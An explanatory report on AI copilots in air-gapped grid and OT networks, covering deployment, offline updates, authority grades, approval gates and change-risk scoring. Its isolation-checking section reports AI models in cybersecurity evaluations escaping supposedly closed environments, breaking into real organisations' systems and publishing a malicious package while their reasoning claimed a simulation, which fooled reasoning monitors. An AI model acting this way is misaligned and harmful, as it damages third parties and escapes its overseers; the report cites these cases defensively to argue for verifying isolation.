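# AI copilots in air-gapped and critical-infrastructure operations: staging, checking and approving machine-proposed changes

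## What an air-gapped AI copilot is and where approval comes in

An air-gapped AI copilot is an AI assistant, usually built on a large language model, that runs inside a network with no connection to the internet or other outside networks. It reads operational data such as alarms, logs and device settings, and proposes actions to a human operator. The *air gap* is the missing connection. Data gets in or out only by controlled physical transfer, such as a drive that someone carries across, or over a link that physically works in only one direction.

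Operators of power plants, electricity grids, water systems, telecom and defence networks isolate some of their networks because an intruder there could do far more than steal files. This isolation also used to keep out AI assistants, most of which run in a vendor's cloud. Some models are now small enough to run on a single local server inside the isolated network, where an assistant can investigate a fault and, in some designs, write a fix. Approval is the step where a person decides whether to apply that fix to live equipment. How much protection it gives depends on what the person can see and check before deciding.

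### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. In the electricity industry, much of the data from OT goes to control rooms, where operators watch the grid and direct switching. The United States has about 140 primary and backup control centres for the high-voltage transmission grid alone. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* that these centres process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds.

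Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, a scheme of levels that starts at the sensors and ends at the corporate network. In December 2025 nine government agencies from seven countries, among them the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), used the model to lay out where AI already appears or might appear. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) the levels look like this:

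| Level | What sits there | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training predictive models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control and data-acquisition systems, operator screens | Predictive models that catch early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
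| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past measurements), production management systems | Predictive maintenance; recommendations that support operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for workflow; joint analysis of OT and IT data for threats |

Language models appear only in the bottom row. CISA and its partners say that operators typically use them at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the control network, and use predictive models at lower levels. An air-gapped copilot departs from that pattern by bringing the language model to the level where the operational data is. The agencies do not forbid this, but they warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", meaning decisions about the physical safety of people and machinery. A firewall setting is not a safety decision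 in that sense, but a bad one can cut off a control room's readings, and operators may soon have to make safety decisions as a result.

### Degrees of isolation

Vendors use "air-gapped" and similar terms for at least four different arrangements. In a full air gap, no cable or radio link connects the system to the outside, and people bring in every update by hand.

A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, and that direction determines what it protects. CISA and its partners want operators to push data out of the control network so that an AI system elsewhere can use it without opening a path back in, which protects equipment from intruders. The diode in Cisco's *Modern Air-Gapped Mission-Critical Networks* (2026) instead lets outside data into the secure network and stops anything from leaking out. This protects secrets, but a malicious file can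 still enter through the diode. Cisco also offers a proxy as an alternative, but a proxy is usually software that relays traffic, and software can be misconfigured.

Cisco, the network equipment maker, plans to offer a "tethered" link for its Cisco IQ assistant. The machine on the customer's site opens an outbound connection to Cisco, sends its identity and some health statistics, and receives software updates and new assessment rules. "Outbound-only" describes which side opens the connection. Data still flows inward, so a tethered network has no air gap, and Cisco sells it as a separate product from the air-gapped one.

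Segmentation is the weakest of the four. It uses software rules to divide shared equipment into zones. In its design paper, Cisco promises "total isolation" at the network edge, and one method it gives is to keep several separate routing tables on the same router. This can be a good control, but the separation is itself configuration, so one bad change can remove it.

The term "air-gapped" is sometimes used even more loosely. Broadcom's *Automating Device and OS Compliance in Air-Gapped Networks with Agentic AI* (2026) describes a product whose AI part gathers information about devices and vulnerabilities in the cloud, while a conventional audit engine runs on site. The AI therefore runs outside the network, which may well be air-gapped itself.

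### Four grades of authority

What the assistant may do is a separate question from where it runs. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in network and IT operations, describes increasing levels of authority. Each level is defined by the system's read tools, its write tools and the checks it cannot bypass. In plain words, the levels are reading, recommending, staging a change and applying it.

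In an invented example of these grades, an electricity distributor runs an isolated control network linking two control-centre servers to 40 substations. One evening, after engineers clean up the firewall rules, readings from six substations stop arriving. An assistant that may only *read* can list the silent substations and find the clean-up in the change log. One that may *recommend* can add that the clean-up probably removed a rule those six depended on, and suggest restoring access. One that may *stage* can write the new firewall rule, ready to load, without changing the live firewall. One that may *apply* can load the rule itself. The distributor's assistant works at the third grade, and has staged a rule that will restore the readings. The engineer on shift has yet to act on it.

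A person still has to act whether a copilot recommends a change or stages it, but staging removes some of the work. An engineer who gets a recommendation in words has to turn it into commands, and may notice a problem while typing them. With a staged change, the commands are already written, so the engineer has to check them deliberately.

Applying a change is a larger step than drafting one, and writers on the subject want the two firmly separated. Bilal and colleagues treat them as separate permissions, so a system can have one without the other. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) puts this separation first among four things network operators need before they can accept language models in their processes. Bilal and colleagues also found comparatively strong evidence for assistants that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for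 systems that come closer to changing configurations.

### Change management, approval and acceptance

Operators had procedures for changing live systems long before they had AI. They keep a *baseline*, the recorded and authorised configuration, and compare every change against it. Someone who wants to alter it files a *change request* describing the change and the reasons for it. After authorisation, staff make the change in a *maintenance window*, a period chosen so that a mistake will do the least harm, and they prepare a *rollback*, a way to return to the previous configuration. CISA and its partners suggest that operators put an advisory system's recommendations through this process. The assistant's firewall rule would then join the same queue as one written by a colleague.

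*Approval* is the step in which a person records authorisation to apply a particular staged change. *Acceptance* is the operator's judgment that the proposal is right, whether or not the operator has checked it. The two may coincide, and people often treat them as one thing, but they can also occur separately. A junior engineer can accept a proposal without having the authority to approve it. A supervisor can approve it because the junior engineer seemed sure. Someone with the authority can also approve it at the end of a long shift without forming much of a judgment, perhaps because the assistant has been right so often that they now trust it by default, which psychologists call automation bias. All three cases leave the same log entry, with a name and a time.

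*Wrong acceptance* means accepting a proposal that the operator should have refused or altered. An approval step exists largely to prevent this, but the log alone is not enough to tell whether it does. A July 2026 draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), which develops the internet's technical standards, is about how to make human review "a meaningful control step rather than a procedural confirmation". The draft is still a work in progress.

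### What is in use

The best-documented assistant that runs offline is in use at two gas power plants. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes it from the perspective of its maker, the turbine manufacturer GE Vernova. When a plant shuts itself down, an engineer has to trace the protective signal backward through control logic with tens of thousands of elements, which can take hours. The assistant uses ordinary software to trace the signal through a map of the logic, and a local language model explains the result. At one plant, the map covers seven controllers and has 221,406 nodes. The database, application and model run on a single server on the premises.

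In a replay of a real shutdown from October 2025, the assistant identified the logic that reacts when a valve's measured position disagrees with its commanded one. A separate tool then looked up the archived measurements, which showed that the command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the reported position stayed near 97, so the valve had not moved. The system reads the plant's alarm server and historian but cannot write to the control system. On the four-grade scale, it reads and explains but does not draft a fix.

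Cisco IQ's air-gapped appliance became generally available in 2026, after the cloud version's release in April. Cisco says it runs without an outside connection and that administrators carry in its updates. It checks configurations against security guidance, tracks ageing hardware and answers questions through a small local language model. The model is an optional add-on that needs graphics processors, so a customer can have the appliance without generative AI. Cisco's design paper also describes root-cause troubleshooting and prioritised recommendations. All of these functions are advisory, and configuration changes in the same design go through separate network controllers.

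Control rooms also use AI assistants, though on less isolated systems. In 2025 the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, began piloting a tool from the software firm OATI that reviews requests to take power plants and lines out of service for maintenance. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, called it a co-pilot whose suggestions would remain advisory. The tool has since gone live. According to Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, it analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and human reviewers make the final decision. Khuhro is an OATI executive, so the figures come from the seller. The tool runs in OATI's private data centres rather than the public cloud, but these are outside the grid operator's own facilities, so it is not offline.

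The US National Laboratory of the Rockies has chosen a local model instead. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows an alarm-analysis tool that runs on the premises, and sums up the effect of utilities' security rules as "No cloud". A tool can run on the premises without being air-gapped, and the slides do not make clear whether this one is.

It is harder to tell whether Dragos EmberAI, an assistant for people who defend industrial networks against hackers, can work offline. SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026) describes an advisory tool that answers questions about equipment, vulnerabilities and network activity, and ranks threats. At the launch in June 2026, Dragos promised that customer data never leaves the customer's environment. Yet in contract terms dated May 2026, customers agree that what they submit "may be processed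 using third-party AI technologies" (Dragos, 2026). These statements can both be true if the third party's model runs on the customer's own machines, and a buyer with an isolated network would want that in writing. The terms also make the customer responsible for any action taken on the assistant's output.

None of these systems stages changes, so the examples of staging come from ordinary networks. Filiposka's slides from GÉANT, the European research-network organisation, describe a model that only generates proposals, which fixed workflow steps then carry out. To move a port to a different virtual network, for instance, the workflow checks that the device and port exist and that the port supports the setting, then requires a person's approval. The copilot from rConfig, which sells configuration software, drafts a repair script that an engineer must deploy with a separate module. NetPilot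 offers an agent that writes and loads configurations with no outside connection, but it loads them onto laboratory networks.

Assistants that run offline and assistants that stage changes for approval both exist, but there is little public evidence of the two combined in a fully isolated network that controls real equipment. Some sites may be doing this unreported, because defence operators rarely publish and isolation limits what evidence gets out. Site rules stop GE Vernova's installations from sending usage data out, for example, so Fu and Gabriel can give no figures for how the assistant affected operators' response times or the plants' availability. Much of the evidence on approving staged changes behind an air gap therefore has to come from connected networks and experiments.

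### What isolation changes

Some of that evidence will apply poorly to isolated sites, where outside help is slow to arrive during a fault. Cisco advertises that it cannot remotely access or influence the systems it has deployed in such networks, so an engineer cannot ask it to log in and look at a problem. The engineer also cannot check the assistant's proposal with a stronger model in the cloud or search the web for the error message, so any second opinion has to come from people and tools already on the inside.

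The assistant's knowledge is also older, because a new security advisory reaches it only when someone carries it in. Cisco shortens the delay by releasing its assessment rules separately from the main software, so customers can bring them in without upgrading everything. Knowledge of the site can go stale too. Fu and Gabriel's system rebuilds its map from a fresh export after each configuration change. If staff skipped that step, the assistant would accurately trace logic that the plant no longer runs.

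A model's failure can have physical consequences. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of AI in critical infrastructure, compares a failure at a bank, which may send someone an unneeded fraud alert, with one in the control system of an electric or water utility, which may cause a power outage. Waiting can also have physical consequences. Until the invented distributor's engineer decides about the firewall rule, control room staff cannot see what is happening at six substations and could miss a breaker tripping at any of them.

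## Installing and updating the assistant inside an isolated network

An isolated site has to run its assistant on its own hardware, from files that someone carries in. Staff choose a model, install it, load manuals and configurations for it to search, connect it to the network's controllers and decide where its logs go. They repeat some of this work with every update. The engineer who has to approve a fix depends on all this work, because an assistant with an outdated manual or a partly tested model can still produce proposals that sound confident.

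### Choosing a model

The first limit is hardware. Without generative AI, the Cisco IQ appliance needs one virtual machine with 48 processor cores and 96 GB of memory to cover up to 5,000 devices, according to its getting-started guide (Cisco, 2026). The language model needs a second virtual machine with a graphics processor (GPU), which must have at least 80 GB of its own memory according to the operations guide (Cisco, 2026). Cisco has validated only one type of GPU and suggests that some alternatives serve one user at a time. A site where several engineers will question the assistant during an outage should test simultaneous use beforehand.

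The model usually comes from the vendor, as with Cisco's small language model, or is an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the parameters of their strongest models and provide access over the internet, so isolated sites mostly do without those models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the resulting gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a score of 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model had a score of 368.

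Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the same model was another 29 days behind in December. An installed model also falls further behind until it is updated, so a site that updates once a year could start three months behind and be fifteen months behind by the next update.

Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills, which are closer to network work, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

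All these figures describe the best open-weight models of any size, and many sites cannot run those. Raschka's model gallery lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters alone would fill seven 80 GB GPUs. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on one high-end gaming GPU matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. A site with a single server should probably plan on the longer figures.

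Whether the lag matters depends on the job. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief Raffi Krikorian argues that cheaper models are capable enough for many routine tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says either kind of model will do for tasks shorter than about eight hours. But that threshold is based on the length of task that a model completes half the time, and an engineer approving changes to a live network needs a much higher success rate. General benchmarks also don't measure how well a model reads a particular site's firewall rules, so the site's staff have to test that themselves.

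### Chinese models in sensitive networks

The strongest open-weight model is Chinese, which is a problem for some operators. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They recommend barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years and cost billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*).

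The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee compare AI models to Huawei's cheap equipment, which spread through American telecom networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar gear. They argue that models are harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. Buyers of vendor-supplied assistants face this problem too, so they should ask the vendor to state in writing which model the assistant derives from.

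The committees drew their evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all connected businesses that used the models for jobs such as customer assistance and coding. An air gap removes some of the risks, since a model on an isolated server cannot send data to its developer or receive instructions from it. It does not remove flaws that the model picked up in training. If a model tended to suggest weak settings for certain equipment, its harmful proposals would look ordinary, and the committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences in behavior.

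One reason to use these models is capability, since Kimi trails the closed models by 84 fewer days than Ergo does. Another is ownership. Mozilla points to farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone with no signal. A site that holds the weights can also keep using and testing the same file for as long as it wants. Still, an operator with government customers has reason to prefer a model from elsewhere, even if it scores lower, because a later ban would force the operator to replace the model and repeat all its tests.

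### Installing the appliance and loading documents

To install Cisco IQ, an administrator downloads the 20 to 25 GB installer from Cisco's cloud portal on a connected machine, carries it into the isolated network and loads it as a virtual machine. Installation can take two hours. The appliance can then start finding devices without any AI. The language model is a separate package of about 30 GB. Cisco recommends copying it from a file server because browser uploads fail after 20 minutes.

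Cisco tells installers to turn off Secure Boot on Microsoft's Hyper-V. Secure Boot blocks system software without a trusted signature from starting, so a site that turns it off relies more heavily on checking the installer before loading it.

Cisco's local model answers questions about the device inventory, but an assistant that drafts fixes also needs the site's manuals, network diagrams and device configurations. These normally go into a local search store. Software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. When an engineer asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds those passages to the model's input, without changing the model's parameters.

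Every part of the assistant's document search has to run inside the network, including the smaller model that converts text into numbers for searching. If staff replace that model, they have to rebuild the whole store, because the old and new numbers are not comparable. They should also strip passwords and keys from configurations before loading them, since the assistant could repeat those secrets to anyone allowed to ask it questions.

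### Accounts and logs

An assistant that only diagnoses and drafts has no need to change anything on the network, so it should have accounts that can only read. Cisco's appliance shows how this can go wrong in practice. The operations guide offers these ways to connect:

| Connection | Account required | What the appliance collects |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to devices, by SNMP | Read-only | Status data |
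| Directly to devices, by SNMP and SSH | Read-only for SNMP, plus an SSH login | Status data and command-line output |
| Through Catalyst Center | Administrator | Full device inventory |

Cisco advises against giving the appliance write access over SNMP, a common protocol for reading a device's status. But Cisco requires an administrator account for Catalyst Center, its controller for managing many devices at once, because the read-only role is "not sufficient" for collecting the inventory. One appliance can connect to 20 of these controllers. Even if the appliance only reads data, anyone who broke into it and extracted the administrator passwords could reconfigure much of the network.

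A site can avoid this by connecting directly to devices with an SSH account that each device restricts to display commands. If it has to use Catalyst Center, it can put a relay in between that lets through only logins and requests for data. The site should also raise an alarm whenever the appliance's account changes a setting.

The logs have to stay on site, but they should also be copied to a second server there, because an intruder or a careless administrator could delete them from the assistant's own server. Cisco (2026) says in its release notes that the appliance stores its activity logs locally and can forward system logs to two other servers. If the assistant drafts changes, the logs should record more than logins, because investigators will want the engineer's question, the passages the search returned, the data the assistant read, the full answer and the version of the model that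 produced it.

### Carrying in an update

Vendors' guides mostly cover the mechanics of offline updates. SUSE, a company that sells Linux and server software, tells customers to download the files outside, move them into the isolated network, set up a local library of software packages, upload the files to it and create a storage area for models. A careful update adds several checks from ordinary security practice:

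1. **Collect outside.** A staff member downloads the update from the publisher, on a connected machine that the site uses for nothing else, and notes the source, version and date.
2. **Check the hash and signature.** A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and almost any alteration to the file produces a different one. Staff compare it with the publisher's value, preferably obtained by another route, because someone who replaced the file on a website could also replace the hash next to it. A digital signature is stronger evidence. Only the holder of the publisher's private key can make one, and staff can check it with a public key they already have.
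3. **Scan for malware.** Some model file formats can run code when a program opens them, so staff should choose formats that hold only data. A scan cannot detect bad advice that a model learned in training.
4. **Transfer.** Someone carries the files in on a drive reserved for the purpose, or sends them through an inward-pointing data diode. A diode has no return path, so the sender cannot find out whether a file arrived damaged. Staff therefore compute the hash again inside.
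5. **Test.** Staff install the new version on a separate machine inside the network and give the old and new versions the same fixed set of problems, with answers that engineers have agreed on.
6. **Promote, and keep the old version.** A named person authorises the switch. Staff keep the previous model together with its settings and search store, so that they can return to it quickly.

A test set can miss a worse update if it scores only whether a proposed change fixes the fault. Suppose the invented electricity distributor updates its assistant a month before its firewall fault, and one test problem is an old fault in which a single substation lost its connection. The old version drafts a rule naming the two control-centre servers and that substation, while the new version drafts a rule for a whole range of addresses. Both rules restore the readings, so a test that checks only for the readings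 gives both versions full marks. A useful test also counts the connections each rule allows and fails a version that allows too many.

Returning to an older version can be difficult. For example, Cisco's appliance rejects a licence file that is no newer than the installed one. Taking a snapshot of the whole virtual machine before each update avoids this problem, but restoring the snapshot removes any logs written since, so staff should copy those elsewhere first.

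### Recording which model gave the advice

A baseline, such as the one that the North American grid rule CIP-010 requires, typically lists a machine's operating system, installed software, open ports and security patches. Staff can replace a model file without changing any of these, because the application that loads the model keeps the same version number and open ports. An auditor comparing the baseline before and after would therefore find no change, even though the assistant may now answer the same question differently.

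Smaller changes can also alter the assistant's output. An administrator might reword the standing instructions that the model reads before each question, compress the model to fit a smaller GPU, or add a folder of manuals to the search store. Cisco releases assessment rules on a different schedule from the application, so two sites with the same software version can get different findings about identical equipment.

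To make these changes visible, the site can add to the baseline the hash of the model file, the software that runs it, its compression and sampling settings, the text of its standing instructions, the date and contents of the search store, and the version of any rule package. Each proposal should then include a reference to that record. Sampling settings belong in the baseline because many models generate text partly at random, so even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently. Staff who want to know exactly what an engineer saw therefore have to save the answer itself.

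When an administrator corrects the Cisco appliance's estimate of how critical a device is, the appliance logs the old value, the new value, the administrator's name and the time. Model changes are more important, so they should be logged in at least as much detail.

### Old advisories and manuals

New rule packages for Cisco IQ, which include checks for newly announced vulnerabilities, generally appear every two weeks. Suppose a site brings in new packages once a month and collects data from its devices daily. If an advisory comes out just too late for one package, the site could wait two weeks for the next package, a month for the next delivery and a day for the next collection, or about six weeks. Cisco nevertheless promises that customers can stay isolated "without ever falling behind the evolving threat landscape".

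Delays in updating the vulnerability rules are less dangerous if people can see how old the rules are. "No known vulnerabilities" should appear with the date of the rule package, because it means only that none were known on that date. Someone outside the network can also read new advisories every day and have the urgent ones carried in immediately.

Out-of-date manuals are harder to notice, because the search looks for passages on a similar subject, and one about last year's firmware can match a question as closely as one about this year's. Staff can reduce the problem by labelling every document with the equipment and firmware version it covers, having the software filter on those labels, and removing superseded documents.

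Copies of configurations can be out of date within hours. In the invented case, engineers clean up the firewall rules and the readings stop that evening. If the assistant collects configurations only at midnight, its copy still contains the rule the engineers deleted, and it may look for a broken cable instead. The distributor therefore starts a new collection after every change. Cisco's appliance also lets administrators collect data on demand, which is worth doing during a fault because the recommended interval between scheduled collections is 24 hours or more.

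### Checking that the network is really isolated

Anthropic found out in 2026 that some supposedly closed test environments had been open to the internet. The tests measured how well its Claude models could hack by having them break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access. In a September assessment of four incidents, Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable and that models had broken into real organisations' systems. Neither the company nor the partner that built the tests had known about the open path, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

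The earliest incident happened in January. Anthropic started looking in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. It missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and found the fourth incident there in August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

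Asking the assistant whether it is offline would not have helped. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and it took the 2026 date on the systems it reached as evidence that they were staged. Another model tested at length whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. Monitors that read a model's reasoning, which Anthropic tested later, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

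These models had instructions to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and an assistant reading substation alarms has much less reason to look for targets. But two specialist organisations shared a mistaken belief about the connection for months, and the operators of a control network could make the same mistake.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor network activity as it happens. It also wants them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. An operator can write its copilot's standing instructions the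 same way.

The operator can test the isolation from the assistant's own server. Staff first set up a listening machine on the internet and confirm that it receives test messages from an ordinary connected computer. Without this check, silence in the real test could just mean that the listening machine was broken. They then send the same messages from the assistant's server, using the assistant's account, and try web connections, name lookups and time requests over both IPv4 and IPv6. None of this traffic should reach the listening machine.

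Cisco's appliance needs a DNS server to translate machine names into addresses, and an isolated site provides one internally. If that server passes unresolved lookups to the internet, a program inside the network can send data out by encoding it in the names it looks up, even though the assistant's own server has no outside connection.

Some paths will not show up in this kind of test, so staff also need to walk round and look for mobile modems, maintenance laptops and machines plugged into two networks. They should be careful about scanning the control equipment, since old controllers can crash when they receive unexpected traffic.

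A firewall that blocks and logs all outgoing traffic from the assistant's server adds a second layer of protection, and its log records which programs try to connect to the outside. The log is worth checking because Cisco's release notes describe a completely isolated appliance, yet Cisco also lists automatic updates "pushed from Cisco IQ" among its features. That wording may cover other versions of the product, but a site should try the automatic update and make sure that it fails. It should also repeat the whole check after any substantial change to the network, because a firewall clean-up like the invented distributor's can open a path by mistake.

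## Deciding what the assistant may change and who must approve

An operator should decide what an assistant may change, and who must approve each kind of change, before the assistant drafts its first fix. An outage is a bad time to argue about whether a firewall rule needs a second signature, because everyone in the control room wants the fault gone. Some limits also have to be built into accounts and software, which takes longer than a shift.

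### Tools and gates

Bilal and colleagues define each grade of authority, numbered *k*, by three sets:

Aₖ = (Readₖ, Writeₖ, Gatesₖ)

An assistant's authority consists of what it can view, what it can change, and which checks it cannot bypass. Its write tools either propose a change, for example by drafting a rule, or execute one. An assistant with no execute tools can only advise, however capable its model is, but giving it a password might increase its authority.

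Their own ladder puts drafting and limited execution on the same rung. An operator that wants drafts and nothing more can take the propose tools from that rung and leave the set of execute tools empty. The invented electricity distributor does this. Its choices, also invented, fill in the longer scheme that Bilal and colleagues call an assurance contract:

| Part of the contract | What it settles | The distributor's choice |
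|---|---|---|
| Tools | What the assistant may read, draft and apply | Reads alarms, logs and configurations; drafts firewall rules into a holding folder; applies nothing to live equipment |
| Required evidence | What it must collect before drafting | A copy of the configuration made since the last change |
| Gates | What a draft must pass | Syntax check, written access policy, human approval |
| Rollout, rollback and audit | How staff apply, undo and record the change | A separate change system loads the rule and keeps the old one |
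| Budgets | When the assistant must stop | 20 minutes or 200 queries per fault, then an engineer takes over |

A gate takes the proposed action, the evidence, the written policy and a list of invariants, and returns 1 (allow) or 0 (refuse). An invariant is a condition that has to hold after any change, such as "no office computer can reach a substation". Passing the gate means only that the proposed action meets the written conditions. If the distributor's policy does not limit how many addresses a rule may admit, a very wide rule will pass. Bilal and colleagues also warn that a gate can be wrong because its data about the network is out of date or the checking software has a bug.

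How hard a gate is to bypass usually depends on who holds the credentials. The distributor's firewalls accept new rules only from the change system's account, and the change system loads nothing without an approval record. Instructing the assistant not to apply changes is much weaker, because the model could misread the instruction or a misleading log entry could override it. Stored passwords matter too. The administrator account that Cisco's appliance needs for Catalyst Center amounts to a set of execute tools, even if the product's menus offer only reports.

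The budgets can include a limit on risk, which Bilal and colleagues write as a requirement that the probability of a policy violation stay below some threshold ε. An independent checker has to estimate that probability over a stated set of incidents, so the model's own confidence does not count. A small threshold takes many tests to demonstrate. To be 95% sure that fewer than one draft in 1,000 breaks policy, the distributor would need about 3,000 test drafts in a row without a violation, and it may see a dozen real firewall faults in a year. Bilal and colleagues present the whole contract as a proposed template and do not claim that anyone has validated every part of it.

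### Keeping proposals apart from the power to commit them

Network engineers call it *committing* when they make a drafted configuration live. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, whose lead author works at Nokia Bell Labs, sets four requirements that an operator should place on any system using language models:

1. Whatever generates a proposal must not have the authority to commit it.
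2. Proposals must come in a form that software can check against policies, safety conditions and reachability limits.
3. Staff must be able to deploy a change in a controlled way, watch the result and recover if it goes wrong.
4. Records must link each request to its inputs, check results, actions and outcomes.

The system must also fail safely when measurements are missing, a tool is down or the operator's request is ambiguous. A drafting assistant does this mostly by asking a question instead of guessing.

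The first requirement matters most because the other three depend on it. If an assistant could commit its own drafts, it could skip the checks, and people would learn from the record what it had done only after it was too late to object. Companies have long tried to separate duties in the same way, by keeping the employee who requests a payment from also releasing it, so that one person's mistake or fraud has to get past somebody else.

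An approval can easily meet this requirement and still be a weaker check because the approver helped draft the change. Suppose an engineer asks for a rule, rejects two drafts, suggests different wording and approves the third. The assistant generated the proposal and a person committed it, as required, but the engineer is now partly its author and may no longer review it as an outsider would. This may be acceptable for small changes. Where a change needs two approvers, at least one should have had no part in drafting it.

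### Sorting changes by who must approve them

How much scrutiny a change needs depends on the harm it could do, how hard it is to undo, and how long the harm could go unnoticed. Delayed detection is easy to overlook because engineers tend to watch the thing they are trying to fix. The table shows one way to turn these three factors into approval rules, and each operator would set its own cut-offs.

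| Score | Approver | Worst plausible harm | Undoing the change | When harm would show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, but logged | No effect on live equipment | Minutes, from the control centre | At once | Collecting a fresh copy of a configuration |
| 1 | One operator | One substation or service out of view | Hours, from the control centre | Within the shift | Restarting a stalled data collector |
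| 2 | Two people | Many substations lost or exposed to intruders | A crew has to travel | Days later, or only if someone looks | Admitting a range of addresses through a firewall |
| 3 | No AI drafting | Injury or damaged equipment | Impossible | Only in the emergency the setting was meant for | Changing a protection relay |

The highest score in any of the three columns decides who must approve a change, because an average would let one low score offset two high ones. In the invented case, the distributor adopted this table months before its firewall fault. The rule its assistant has now staged lets a whole range of maintenance addresses contact all 40 substations, although to the engineer on shift it looks like a routine repair for six. An engineer could delete the rule within minutes, so it scores 0 for undoing. But an intruder on any machine in that range could use it to reach every substation,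 so it scores 2 for harm. It also scores 2 for detection, because unused access sets off no alarm. The average is 1.3, which rounds down to 1 and would require only one operator. The highest score is 2, so two people must approve the rule.

Ordinary software outside the assistant should calculate the score from the text of the change. The assistant would probably describe its rule by its purpose, "restore readings from six substations", and a busy approver could easily mistake that for everything the rule allows. A program that counts the senders and destinations the rule permits does not rely on the description.

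The program also has to assess related changes together. Otherwise, an assistant or an impatient engineer could split one rule for 40 substations into 40 separate rules, each of which might need only one approver. Auditors from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found a similar problem among electricity generators in 2026. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an account of the audits by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that several companies had each rated their own systems low-impact while somebody else controlled their plants from one shared point. Taken together, the plants met the criteria for the medium rating.

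The bottom row's ban on drafting goes further than official guidance. CISA and its partners advise against letting language models make safety decisions, but an engineer who checks a model's draft still makes the decision. However, a protection relay, which opens a breaker when it detects a fault, can carry a wrong setting for years before a fault reveals it, and an engineer who starts from a plausible draft may never work out the setting independently. The ban does rule out some help, since a good model might catch human mistakes. An operator can keep some of that benefit by having people write the setting first, then using the assistant to flag possible problems.

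The assistant's own permissions, the gates and the approval table also belong in the bottom row, because a mistake in any of them weakens every other row. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* lists changes that should reopen an earlier approval of an AI tool, including a new model version, broader permissions for its service account, a newly connected system and a change to the points where a person has to sign off. Vendors can make some of these changes in connected products without the customer asking. In an isolated network, they arrive with an update that someone carries in, so staff can compare the tool's permissions before and after each update.

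### The Rogers outage

Early on 8 July 2022, engineers at the Canadian telecom company Rogers deleted a filter from some of its routers, and more than 12 million customers lost service. The outage shows how a run of successful changes can weaken scrutiny of the next one, although no AI was involved. The fullest public account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecom regulator.

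Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. It had initially rated the upgrade's risk "High". Its rating algorithm gave credit for earlier success, so as phases went through without trouble, the rating fell to "Medium" and then to "Low" for the sixth. A "Low" rating meant that staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory, seek approval from higher up or examine it more closely.

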